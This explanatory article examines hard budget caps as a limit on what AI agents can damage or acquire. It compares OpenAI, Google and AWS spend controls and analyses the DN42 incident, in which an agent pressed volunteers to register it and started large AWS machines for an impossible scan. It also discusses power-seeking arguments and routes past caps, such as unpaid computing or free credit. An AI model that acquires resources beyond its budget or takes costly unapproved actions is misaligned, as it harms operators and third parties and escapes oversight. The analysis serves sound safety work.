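# Hard budget caps as a limit on what AI agents can damage and acquire

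## What a budget cap is and what it can be asked to limit

A hard budget cap, or hard cap, is a spending limit at which a provider refuses an AI agent's further paid requests. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and services. It might search the web, run code, rent a computer or buy a data file, often with no person approving each step. The charges go to the account of the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it. Operators set caps mainly to avoid large bills. Caps also have some appeal as a safety measure because nearly everything an agent does costs money, so an agent that can no longer pay should sooner or later stop. How well a cap works for this purpose depends on how the costs arise and on what the agent can get without paying.

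### How an agent spends money

The first cost is use of the model, which providers meter in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a word fragment. They usually charge one price for input tokens (instructions, documents, results of earlier steps) and a higher one for output tokens. Some models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, notes that providers bill for this reasoning even though the usual setting for maximum output does not limit it. According to Khan, an agent that keeps retrying a failing step for a few cents a time can spend thousands of dollars before the operator notices. Ordinary long tasks also use many tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of very long programming tasks on which agents averaged 27.2 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical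 flat price of $3 per million tokens, one attempt would cost about $82.

The second cost is machines. Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour or the second, and they generally charge for as long as a machine is on, even if it does nothing useful.

A budget cap can also limit purchases, which an agent makes with a card or a digital wallet. Cards are poorly suited to small purchases because of their fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard online rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent data request would be about thirty times its price. Developers have therefore built payment protocols such as x402, which let an agent pay for a single web request in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents increasingly buying data and computation this way and proposes a banking layer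 in which the owner sets the spending limits.

An agent can run up all of these costs at once, and a cap on one of them may miss most of the bill. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave agents built on 12 models a wallet and 76 financial research questions, and computed the cost of each run as

> cost = data purchases + (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

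The budget in each task covered only the data purchases. The agent built on Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.2028 on the model, so the budget governed about 0.3% of the cost. Across the 12 models, the model's share of research spending ran from 58.4% to 99.9%. (The three work for BlockRun, which also operates the gateway that carried the model calls. The split depends on listed prices and on how cheap the data was, and would look different for an agent that buys expensive things.)

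### Caps, alerts, balances and quotas

People use the term "budget cap" for several arrangements that work quite differently when nobody is watching. Suppose a historian wants to spend $100 on having an agent transcribe a collection of scanned letters. At invented prices, the agent spends $6 an hour on a model, sending it 1.5 million tokens at $2 per million and getting back 0.3 million at $10 per million. It also keeps two rented machines running at $2 an hour each, which brings the total to $10 an hour.

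With a hard cap of $100, the provider refuses paid requests after ten hours and the agent stops, perhaps halfway through a letter. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) calls usage limits a quick but naive fix because of this drawback: users who hit them waste the tokens used on the unfinished work. It also repeats an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget, which is a reason to have limits anyway. The provider may not refuse requests as soon as the agent reaches the cap. This lag is the enforcement delay, and whatever the agent spends beyond the cap is the overshoot.

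A spend alert set at $100 notifies the historian after ten hours, but the spending continues. If the historian is asleep and reads the alert eight hours later, the bill is $180.

A prepaid balance is money that the operator deposits in advance and from which the provider deducts its charges. If nothing refills it, the balance works much like a cap, and a deposit of $100 runs out after ten hours. But OpenAI, for instance, turns automatic reloading on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. With reloading on, the $100 is only the first deposit, and the total is limited by the monthly reload limit, if the historian set one, or by the payment card.

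On a postpaid account, the provider bills after use, so charges can exceed what the operator has or expects. If the historian forgets about the agent for 30 days, the invoice will be $7,200.

A quota limits a quantity, such as the number or size of machines, instead of money. A quota of two machines limits machine charges to $4 an hour but does not affect the $6 an hour for the model. It limits how fast one part of the bill can grow, but sets no ceiling on the total. It is still useful, because an agent without one could start forty machines and spend $80 an hour on them. Model providers set similar limits, called rate limits, on how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time. OpenAI distinguishes these from both spend controls and the prepaid balance.

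*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends combining spending caps with other wallet restrictions: time limits, lists of approved payees, emergency revocation and thresholds above which a human must approve a payment. It also recommends placing the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. The payee list restricts where money can go, which a cap on the amount does not.

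### Three things a cap might limit

People who hope a cap will make an agent safer may want it to limit the operator's losses, the resources the agent gains, or the losses other people suffer.

The operator's loss is the closest to what a cap actually controls, though the two are not identical. Bhati's breakdown of what it costs to deliver software with agents has nine terms, among them the model, tools, rented computing, human review, rework and incidents. A cap at the model provider covers the first of these and perhaps a few more. If the historian's agent overwrites the only copy of the scans, the loss could be many times the $100, and none of it would show up on the capped account. For spending as such, one can write

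> spending from the capped account ≤ cap + overshoot

This is true by definition, because overshoot means spending beyond the cap. How large the overshoot gets is an empirical question. If it is $5, the historian has a working cap, but if it is $5,000, her cap is in practice only a spend alert. The statement also applies to only one account, so an operator who puts a $100 cap on each of three accounts has agreed to spend up to $300.

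Resource acquisition means an agent's gaining of computing power, money, accounts or access beyond what it was given. Purchases are only one route to resources, so the accounting needs more terms:

> resources gained = bought from the capped account + bought with other income + taken + given free

Adding up the terms requires valuing everything in dollars, which is easy for machine time but rather artificial for something like a stolen password. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap overshoots by $5 and spends the whole $105 on computing. It also earns $40 by selling something and spends that on more computing, uses $300 worth of a university's machine time without permission, and collects $50 in free trial credit, for a total of $495. If the operator halves the cap to $50 and the overshoot and everything else stay the same, the total falls to $445, a drop of about a tenth.

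The cap enters only the first term of that sum, and even there it is an upper limit, since the agent can spend money and get nothing for it. In a separate set of payment tasks, Chen and colleagues had simulated sellers ask for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters, which lost the operator money and gained the agent nothing. A cap can also indirectly affect the other three terms, though nothing guarantees that it will. For example, if the $105 pays for the machine on which the agent earns its $40, a much lower cap would have shrunk the second term as well.

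Neither statement covers harm to third parties. Suppose the letters contain medical details of living people, and the agent publishes the transcriptions on an open web page. Publishing costs almost nothing, so the account stays well under $100, but the people in the letters are harmed. A cap limits how many paid actions the agent can take, so it may well limit harms that need volume, such as sending millions of messages. But it would limit harm in general only if there were also a ceiling on harm per dollar, and it is hard to see what would set that ceiling when a single cheap action can do a great deal of damage.

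Some designers of agent software explicitly keep these things separate. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer that runs and supervises agents, in which a budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not grant permission for it. *Agent libOS* also acknowledges that an accounting failure after an agent has acted on the outside world cannot undo the action. Bhati likewise separates a money budget, the first kind of limit, from a risk budget, the third kind, which covers the expected impact of a failure, how reversible it is and how far it spreads. Bhati's work is a proposal for how organisations should decide, and it reports no measurements of how well the approach works.

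### Which limit binds

An agent usually runs under several limits at once. The binding constraint is the one that stops it first, so that loosening it would let the agent get more. Suppose machines cost $2 an hour, the agent has ten hours, and machine time is all it buys. Then

> machine-hours = the smaller of (cap ÷ $2) and (machine quota × 10 hours)

If an agent has a budget cap of $100, which pays for 50 machine-hours, and a quota of 20 machines, which would allow 200, it reaches the cap first. Doubling the cap would therefore double the machine-hours the agent gets, while a larger quota would make no difference.

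If the cap is raised to $1,000 and the quota stays at 20 machines, the money would pay for 500 machine-hours, but the quota still allows only 200, which cost $400. The quota is now the binding limit, and $600 is left unspent. Raising the cap to $10,000 would not give the agent any more hours, whereas doubling the quota to 40 machines would give it another 200. An operator who saw this agent stop at $400 would be wrong to credit the cap.

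The same test applies to the other routes. If an agent has the access and skill to use someone else's machines without paying, the cap on its account does not limit its computing power, however strictly the provider enforces it.

### Why an agent might seek more than its budget

This would matter less if agents had no tendency to seek resources beyond their budgets. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the classic argument that they would. It claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's conference presentation, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot would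 try to get more of them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued more. But agents with no easy way to acquire resources may often find that acquiring more is not worth it. A hard cap stops an agent from buying more resources once the money is gone, but it doesn't make other ways of acquiring them any harder.

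The main objection is that this reasoning moves too quickly from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The conclusion that AI will disempower humanity requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. He also argues that language models understand instructions better than the simple systems in the standard examples do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to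 cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence of what the model understands, but rather weak evidence of how an agent with tools and a hard task would behave.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier sceptical work by Thorstad and others. He models an agent whose goals are unknown as one with randomly drawn preferences over outcomes, and finds at least some truth in the claim that such agents tend to pursue power. But without knowing something about an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of two options gives it more power, and that limits its predictions. The result predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an agent transcribing letters does not have.

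The question for budget caps is much smaller than the one about catastrophe. An agent whose task needs $300 of computing and whose account allows $100 has an ordinary reason to look for the other $200 elsewhere, and Thorstad grants that most people pursue money some of the time. His concern for other things, rather than a limit on his account, keeps him from robbing a bank. Neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's can settle whether present agents have comparable restraint, or what they do when there is an easy way to get more, because both are theoretical and include no test of an actual agent.

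## The DN42 scan, in which an AI agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill

In May 2026 an agent with access to a cloud account cost its operator several thousand dollars in about a day. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), is the fullest account of the case, and later write-ups rely on it. DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a hobby network whose participants link their own machines over the internet and practise running the routing and naming systems that the real internet uses. Volunteers operate it, and according to its website it has no central authority.

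### What happened

On 9 May an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. The sender described itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. The agent's instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The maintainers pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it needed its user's permission to write code, they told it to ask for it.

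Making an index meant port scanning, which is sending probes to many addresses to find out which machines answer and what services they offer. Many DN42 participants don't mind this. By custom, people announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate, according to a post by Lan Tian that *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026) reprints in part.

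The operator gave permission, and later the same day the agent submitted a proposal. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance from Lan Tian's account, the agent planned to scan an enormous block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). It had started five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines for the job, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent also set up load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

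As first proposed, the scan could not have been completed at any price. The block holds 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. Scanning even a standard small portion of it, with 2^64 addresses, would take roughly 4,000 years at 100 Gbps if each probe used about 700 bits. Spending on an ordinary job stops when the job is done, but spending on this scan would have continued until a limit or a person stopped it.

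The agent repeatedly reminded the maintainers that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". By then the participants had reached what Lan Tian calls a "silent consensus" to waste its tokens and its AWS money. They had it calculate scanning times and work through an opt-out procedure, which ended with a website listing participants' "Network Color and Happiness Level". One of them sent it to a tarpit, a fake blog of generated nonsense meant to clog an AI model's input. The agent reported that the page contained only random words. They also tried to make it waste outgoing traffic, which cloud providers usually charge for.

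After about a day the operator stopped the agent, writing that the cost was too high. An email to the mailing list then listed the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the digital currency Ethereum to cover it. The participants refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. According to the operator, the bill had grown so large because the agent repeatedly applied a CloudFormation template, a file listing resources that AWS creates together as a "stack". This duplicated the machines, load balancers and functions.

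### What rests on the operator's word

Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, examines the evidence fairly carefully. The original request and the email are not public, so outsiders rely on Lan Tian's account of them. Lan Tian in turn relies on the operator for the size of the bill, the reduction and the repeated template. The figure for the bill comes from messages rather than an invoice, and the post gives it as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another, a trivial difference.

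One participant thought from the start that the request didn't read much like an agent's, and wondered whether it was a scam. The operator later asked strangers for money. This doesn't prove it was a scam, since someone who had just received a large bill might well do the same, but nobody has ruled out that part of the story was invented.

The explanation about the template is at least plausible. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each large machine, the original five would cost $300 in a day, less than a twentieth of the bill. One participant complained of "30 aws servers", which would be six copies of the original set, but even 30 machines would cost only $1,800 in the same time. The rest of the bill would have to come from more copies, or from the load balancers, functions and traffic.

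It is also unclear what limits the operator had set. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* claims there was no billing alarm or cap. Kelly points out that the public record doesn't show whether any alert existed, which seems the safer reading. No control worked in time, but without knowing which were in place, we can't use the case to judge any particular one.

### The same day with a limit on money

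Over 24 hours, $6,531.30 comes to about $272 an hour, or $79 an hour on the reduced bill. The actual rate probably varied. If the agent kept adding copies of the stack, the charges would have started slowly and then sped up. The table shows the running total under two assumptions, a constant rate and a rate that climbs steadily from zero.

| Hours since the first machine started | Spent at a constant rate | Spent at a steadily rising rate |
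|---|---|---|
| 1 | $272 | $11 |
| 8 | $2,177 | $726 |
| 12 | $3,266 | $1,633 |
| 24 | $6,531 | $6,531 |

A $50 spend alert might not have arrived before the charges appeared on the operator's card, by which time the full $6,531 had been spent. AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. The alert could also have come sooner, since Kelly quotes AWS documentation stating that budget information is updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. After 8 hours, between $726 and $2,177 would already have been spent, and the operator would still have had to read the alert, find the machines and switch them off.

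A budget action is a response that AWS carries out automatically when spending passes a threshold, without waiting for the operator. The documentation's example is a permissions change that prevents anyone from creating more resources in the account. But budget actions use the same delayed data, so this one too might have taken 8 to 24 hours, and it would not have shut down machines that were already running. If the agent had started every machine at the beginning, blocking new ones at hour 12 would have saved nothing by hour 24. If it had been adding machines steadily, the block would have frozen spending at $272 an hour and the day's bill would have been about $4,900, a quarter less. An action that also shut down the running machines at hour 12 would have held the bill to $3,266 in the first case and $1,633 in the second.

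A prepaid balance of $50 looks far stricter. It would have lasted 11 minutes at the constant rate, or about two hours at the rising one, and $50 is ten months' rent for the $5 server that could have done the job. These times assume, though, that the provider deducts charges as they arise. If it works from data that is a day old, the account shows $50 all day and then drops to about minus $6,480. The provider can then try to collect the debt or write it off. In that case the prepaid balance might change who bears the loss, but it would not have prevented the spending. Something similar happened anyway when AWS gave up $4,637 of its claim, about 71% of the bill. (How quickly providers enforce their own caps varies a good deal.)

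A cap on the agent's model account would not have limited the AWS bill. Kelly makes the same point about tools that limit model costs. Such a cap might even have increased the bill, because an agent that has run out of tokens can't switch off the machines it has started, and they keep adding to the bill until someone else shuts them down.

The only limit the agent mentioned was that its AWS key would expire the following week. If the key had seven days left, the agent could have spent about $45,700 at the constant rate before the key expired. Resources already running would have stayed on after that, because an expired key only prevents new requests.

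### Limits that apply when the agent requests a machine

A limit on machine size would have prevented the agent from spending anything on large machines. AWS offers quotas on the number of machines and other resources in an account, as well as service control policies, which are rules about what an organisation's accounts may do. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends using such a policy to block expensive machine types. AWS would then have refused the agent's first request for an m8g.12xlarge.

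AWS can apply a quota as soon as an agent requests machines, because the request states their type and number and AWS already knows how many the account is running. A spending limit based on billing data has to wait. The cost of a machine depends on how long it runs and how much data it sends, and nobody knows either at the time of the request, so AWS has to measure the use as it happens and bill for it afterwards.

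But the total under a quota still grows with time:

> machine charges ≤ machines allowed × highest hourly price allowed × hours they run

Five small machines at an assumed $0.05 an hour cost $6 a day. If the operator forgot them for 30 days, they would cost $180, still far less than $6,531. A limit on machine size needs a limit on number as well, because otherwise the agent could start any number of small machines. Reaching $272 an hour would take more than 5,400 of them, but the agent could start that many by applying a template repeatedly.

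Traffic is a more serious gap. One small machine that costs $1.20 a day to rent can send 450 gigabytes an hour if it transmits continuously at 1 Gbps. At an assumed $0.05 per gigabyte, that adds $540 a day to the bill. The load balancers and Lambda functions would also need their own limits.

InfoQ reports another case in which a quota on machines would not have helped. Attackers stole the AWS keys of a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in a day by calling Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. They needed no machines of their own. The agency's application was designed to use only Haiku, but its keys gave access to all the models. A rule restricting the keys to Haiku would have blocked calls to the other models at the moment of the request, just as a size rule blocks a large machine, but it would not have limited the number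 of calls to Haiku.

Human approval of each new machine also takes effect at the request. If the operator is asleep, the request waits and no money is spent. How much this would have helped depends on how carefully the operator read the requests. They had already allowed the agent to write code, and the agent claimed that its powerful machines would keep the scanning "unobtrusive", so they might well have approved the first five. At the assumed $2.50 an hour each, those machines would have cost $300 by the end of the day. Approval would probably have saved money when the agent requested the second copy of the stack, since someone who remembers approving five machines has reason to ask why the agent wants five more. If the operator had instead approved the template once for all later uses, the duplication would have gone through unnoticed.

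InfoQ also recommends sending alerts when an agent creates a cloud resource, because AWS logs a machine's start within minutes, but its cost can take up to a day to appear. If spending was constant, an alert after ten minutes would have reached the operator when the agent had spent about $45. But if the operator had been asleep for the next eight hours, the agent would still have spent nearly $2,200 more.

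Kelly's main reservation about quotas and policies is that they don't account for what a run has already spent. They treat a request for one small machine the same way whether the agent has spent $2 or $2,000. Kelly has an interest in pointing this out, since Waxell sells software that checks an agent's calls before they go out, but the criticism seems right. Kelly also concedes that such software can't control an agent that has its own AWS key and can call AWS directly.

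### What a cap would have done for the volunteers

The volunteers worried mainly about the scanning traffic. Many of them use small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) to 1 Gbps, so 100 Gbps is 100 to 1,000 times what one such server can carry. The scan doesn't seem to have reached them. The operator was still asking the maintainers to accept the agent's registration when they stopped it, which suggests that the agent had never properly joined the network.

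If the agent had joined DN42, a $50 cap would have given little protection. Even if AWS had enforced it without delay, the scan could have overwhelmed the slower connections within seconds and continued until the money ran out. A scan from a cheaper server could also have done harm. A $5-a-month server with a 1 Gbps connection, like those some participants have, can send ten times what a 100 Mbps connection can carry, and $50 would pay for ten months of this.

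The operator's proposal would have helped the volunteers more. The operator promised to restart with a restricted AWS key and a 100 Mbps limit on scanning, though there is no evidence that they did. A traffic limit directly reduces the burden on other people's connections, whatever the traffic costs. DN42's customs of announcing scans and letting people opt out also reduce that burden, and they are free to follow.

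The agent also took up the maintainers' time. They had to read its first request, close it and check the proposal. They chose to do much of the rest, and seem to have enjoyed it. A cap on the AWS account wouldn't have reduced the unwanted work, because messaging a maintainer requires no rented machines. A cap on the model account would have reduced it only if the cap was very low. At the model prices invented for the historian's letters, a comment that takes 50,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 11 cents. A budget of $50 would pay for about 450 such comments, far more than a group of volunteers would want to read.

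A working budget cap would probably have spared the network the request for donations, since there would have been no large bill to share. InfoQ reports that the network banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can participate. That rule deals with both the traffic and the lost time, provided the maintainers can recognise an agent when one applies. They recognised this one easily because it announced what it was and tried to skip the registration guide, but another agent had sent in a correct registration about two months earlier.

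## The spending limits of OpenAI, Google and AWS

To enforce a spending limit, a provider has to measure an agent's use, price it and add it to a running total. Once the total reaches the limit, the provider has to make the systems that accept requests refuse new ones. These steps cause the enforcement delay, which ranges from minutes to about a day, depending on the provider and the service.

### What each provider caps

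OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which other programs, including agents, can call. Customers can divide their account, called an organisation, into projects with separate keys and settings. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers can set a monthly hard limit on a project, the whole organisation or both. Once recorded spending reaches a limit, OpenAI rejects further requests with a 429 error and a code identifying which limit was reached. Requests keep failing until the next month begins or someone raises or removes the limit.

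OpenAI warns that the limit is not enforced instantly and that recorded spending can slightly exceed it. It gives no figure for the delay and doesn't state who pays for the excess. The customer presumably does, since the excess counts as recorded spending.

Google has two systems. The older one covers only the API for its Gemini models. On 16 March, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for individual projects. It put the delay in enforcing them at about 10 minutes and made customers responsible for anything they spend in that time. Google also sets its own monthly ceiling on each billing account, covering all linked projects. According to Google's *Billing*, this is $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 in the second tier and between $20,000 and $100,000 or more in the third.

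The newer system belongs to Google Cloud, the company's general cloud business. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced it on 28 July as a public preview. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services can be capped: the Gemini API, two services that run customers' code on demand, and a platform for building AI applications. Ordinary rented machines can't be, so an agent like the one in the DN42 case could have rented them on Google Cloud without reaching such a cap.

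Nambi promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs can take more than a day to appear, so Google Cloud uses quick estimates. For services without such estimates, caps rely on ordinary billing data and take much longer to work. The estimates use list prices, without discounts or credits, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose service after about $800 in real charges. Customers pay for any spending over the cap, so Google Cloud recommends setting it slightly below the most they can afford.

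AWS's budget actions, which were slow in the DN42 case, depend on billing data that may be 8 to 24 hours old. AWS's community site, re:Post, recommends a separate budget for each team's use of AI models on Bedrock, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100%, but adds that a hard limit needs a further enforcement step. InfoQ suggests watching for unusual spending on Bedrock rather than on the whole account, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

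AWS's newer controls are in AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS, customers can limit the steps, time and tokens an agent uses per call. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes a policy customers can write to add up an agent's spending in a session and block the next purchase once the total reaches the budget. On 18 August AWS made AgentCore Payments generally available. NCFA (2026) reports that it lets AWS enforce limits on how much an agent may spend on data or services, and for how long.

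AWS can check each purchase against a session policy as the agent attempts it, without waiting for the monthly bill. The policy can still allow some overspending. If it blocks purchases only once the total reaches $100, an agent that has spent $99 can make a $10 purchase and finish at $109. The policy also applies only to calls that pass through AgentCore, so an agent with another way to pay can avoid it.

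Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, distinguishes limits on a single run, which AWS and Anthropic offer, from limits on a month's bill, which OpenAI and Google offer. Neither kind fully replaces the other. If each run may cost up to $20, an operator who starts 500 runs can still spend $10,000. Under a monthly limit of $10,000, one faulty run can use up the whole amount. Baker also points out that a provider can cap only the spending it bills for, so Google's cap doesn't limit what a team spends on Claude.

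| Control | What it covers | Delay | Who pays the overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | A month's API spending by a project or organisation | Not instantaneous; OpenAI gives no figure | Presumably the customer |
| Gemini API project cap | A month's Gemini spending by one project | About 10 minutes | The customer |
| Google Cloud spend cap | A month's spending on one service in one project | Minutes for AI services, a day or more for any service without early estimates | The customer |
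| AWS budget action | Whatever spending the budget tracks | Often 8 to 24 hours | The customer, unless AWS waives it |
| AgentCore session policy | Purchases in one agent session | AWS checks before the next purchase | The customer |

### How far spending can pass a cap

Suppose an agent reaches its cap and the provider takes ten minutes to notice and refuse further requests. The agent can spend no more in that time than its highest rate allows, so

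> overshoot ≤ highest spending rate during the delay × delay

The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average. At that rate, ten minutes of overshoot would come to about $45. With a $50 cap, the operator would have paid about $95, nearly twice the cap but less than 2% of the $6,531 bill.

Some agents spend far faster. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from an AI risk report by Mandiant, Google's security firm. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. At that average rate, a ten-minute delay would have cost about $8,300 or more.

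Help Net Security doesn't name the company or its cloud provider, or say whether the account had a cap. The case is therefore evidence of how fast an agent can spend, but not of how well any provider's cap works. The table gives the overshoot at three spending rates, assuming the agent spends steadily for the whole delay. The first rate, $10 an hour, is that of the historian's agent.

| Delay | At $10 an hour | At $272 an hour | At $50,000 an hour |
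|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.17 | $4.50 | $830 |
| 10 minutes | $1.70 | $45 | $8,300 |
| 1 hour | $10 | $272 | $50,000 |
| 8 hours | $80 | $2,177 | $400,000 |

The size of the cap doesn't affect the overshoot. The accounting agent would have spent a $50 cap in under four seconds and a $5,000 cap in six minutes, and a ten-minute delay would have added about $8,300 in either case. That delay is acceptable for the historian but far too long for the accounting firm. To keep the overshoot below $100 at the accounting agent's rate, a provider would have to start refusing requests within about seven seconds of the agent reaching the cap.

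The formula also needs another term for work that the provider has already accepted. Google Cloud lets requests in progress finish after the cap takes effect, and Google warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can push a Gemini project over its cap. More fully, then,

> overshoot ≤ (highest spending rate × delay) + cost of finishing accepted work

The second term is usually small for short requests. If the accounting agent had 20 calls in progress when the refusals began, they would have added about $66. A batch job can add much more. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per document, a job of 100,000 documents that the provider accepted just before spending reached the cap could add as much as $2,000.

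An operator rarely knows in advance how fast a faulty agent will spend, but a rate limit can cap the speed. Suppose a project may use at most a million tokens a minute, and its most expensive tokens cost $10 per million. It can then spend at most $10 a minute on tokens, or $100 over a ten-minute delay. If the operator cuts the rate limit to a tenth, the maximum overshoot falls to $10. Limits on the number of calls help too. The accounting agent made more than 250 calls a minute. With a limit of 20 a minute at the same price per call, the ten-minute overshoot would have been about $670 instead of $8,300. Tight limits also slow down legitimate work, so they suit an agent with a steady workload better than one with occasional bursts.

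A customer complaint, which nobody has publicly verified, suggests that Google's delay may sometimes be longer than ten minutes. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, David wrote that he had set a limit of €600 and that his charges reached €1,006.55 on 30 and 31 May 2026. A ten-minute delay would explain the €406.55 excess only if the project was spending about €2,400 an hour. If the excess built up evenly over a day, at about €17 an hour, a ten-minute delay would account for less than €3 of it. David gives only a total for the two days, so it is unclear whether a short burst of spending got through before the cap took effect or the cap failed for hours. Google's terms leave the customer responsible for overages in either case.

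### How OpenAI withdrew its hard limits and restored them

A cap also helps only as long as the provider keeps offering it. OpenAI introduced cost limits for enterprise customers' projects on 16 April 2024 and extended them to pay-as-you-go customers on 15 May, according to its *Changelog*. These were meant to be hard limits. *OpenAI*, a blog post by Willison from that month, quotes the explanation next to the setting, which said that above the limit "subsequent API requests will be rejected". Willison was pleased that he could now put an experimental demo online without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

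The next steps are harder to date because OpenAI's changelog entries for February to July 2026 don't mention a removal. The evidence that the limits had stopped working comes from customers. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer noticed that the organisation's monthly limit had become an alert without any notification. In a later thread, *Project limits not being respected*, another customer set a $1 limit on a test project and went past it. OpenAI sent a warning email but kept accepting requests. The customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed project limits were now only notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

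ea016, in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, posted in mid-October 2025 that the hard limits had gone "a few months ago". This would put the change around the middle of 2025. Baker, however, dates the removal to 2026, and customers disagreed about it as well. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread that existed by early May 2026, one customer reported that the settings had disappeared and that a project had spent $1,800 on a $1,000 cap. Another participant replied that no hard limit had worked for about a year. Someone else insisted that the project limits had stopped spending until five days earlier, though only a few minutes after it passed the limit.

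OpenAI may have withdrawn the limits at different times for different customers, which would reconcile these accounts, but nothing it has published confirms this. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI added a way for customers' software to manage spend alerts, and on 22 July it announced hard limits for organisations and projects. In its changelog, OpenAI presents the hard limits as an addition and doesn't mention the earlier ones.

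One participant guessed that OpenAI had disabled the old limits because delays in its usage data let some requests through anyway. That is possible, but it would be a rather weak reason, since the new limits also allow some excess and are still far better than an email. In the meantime, customers still had other limits, such as the prepaid balance and the monthly ceiling that OpenAI itself assigns. According to ea016, that ceiling was $200,000 in the highest tier, which is far too high to protect a small experiment. Baker concludes that customers shouldn't rely on a seller to limit its own sales. Baker writes for Torii, which has a commercial interest here because it helps companies track their software spending, but the history supports some caution. An operator who depends on a cap could repeat the $1 test from time to time at little cost.

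### What a hard stop interrupts

Providers have reasons besides revenue to hesitate over hard limits. OpenAI warns that these limits can interrupt production traffic, meaning requests from services that users depend on. If a company's customer-service chatbot and its experimental agent share a project, a runaway agent can use up the budget and take the chatbot offline for the rest of the month. Putting the two in separate projects with separate caps mostly solves this.

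An agent in one project can still cut off the others if the projects share a limit. When a Gemini billing account reaches its tier's ceiling, Google pauses the API for every linked project until the first of the next month. An agent spending $272 an hour on Gemini would exhaust the $250 ceiling of a new account in 55 minutes, even if the other projects had spent almost nothing. When a prepaid balance reaches zero, the keys in all the linked projects also stop working at once.

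Google sometimes seems to stop customers too early as well. In another unverified report, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a customer said the Gemini API had refused requests for about 15 hours, although the project had used ¥9,089, less than half its cap. The customer had set the cap more than an hour before posting, so Google may still have been enforcing an older, lower one. Delays in billing data can cause both errors, because a provider stops requests too late if recent charges haven't registered yet, and too early if a higher cap or a new payment hasn't.

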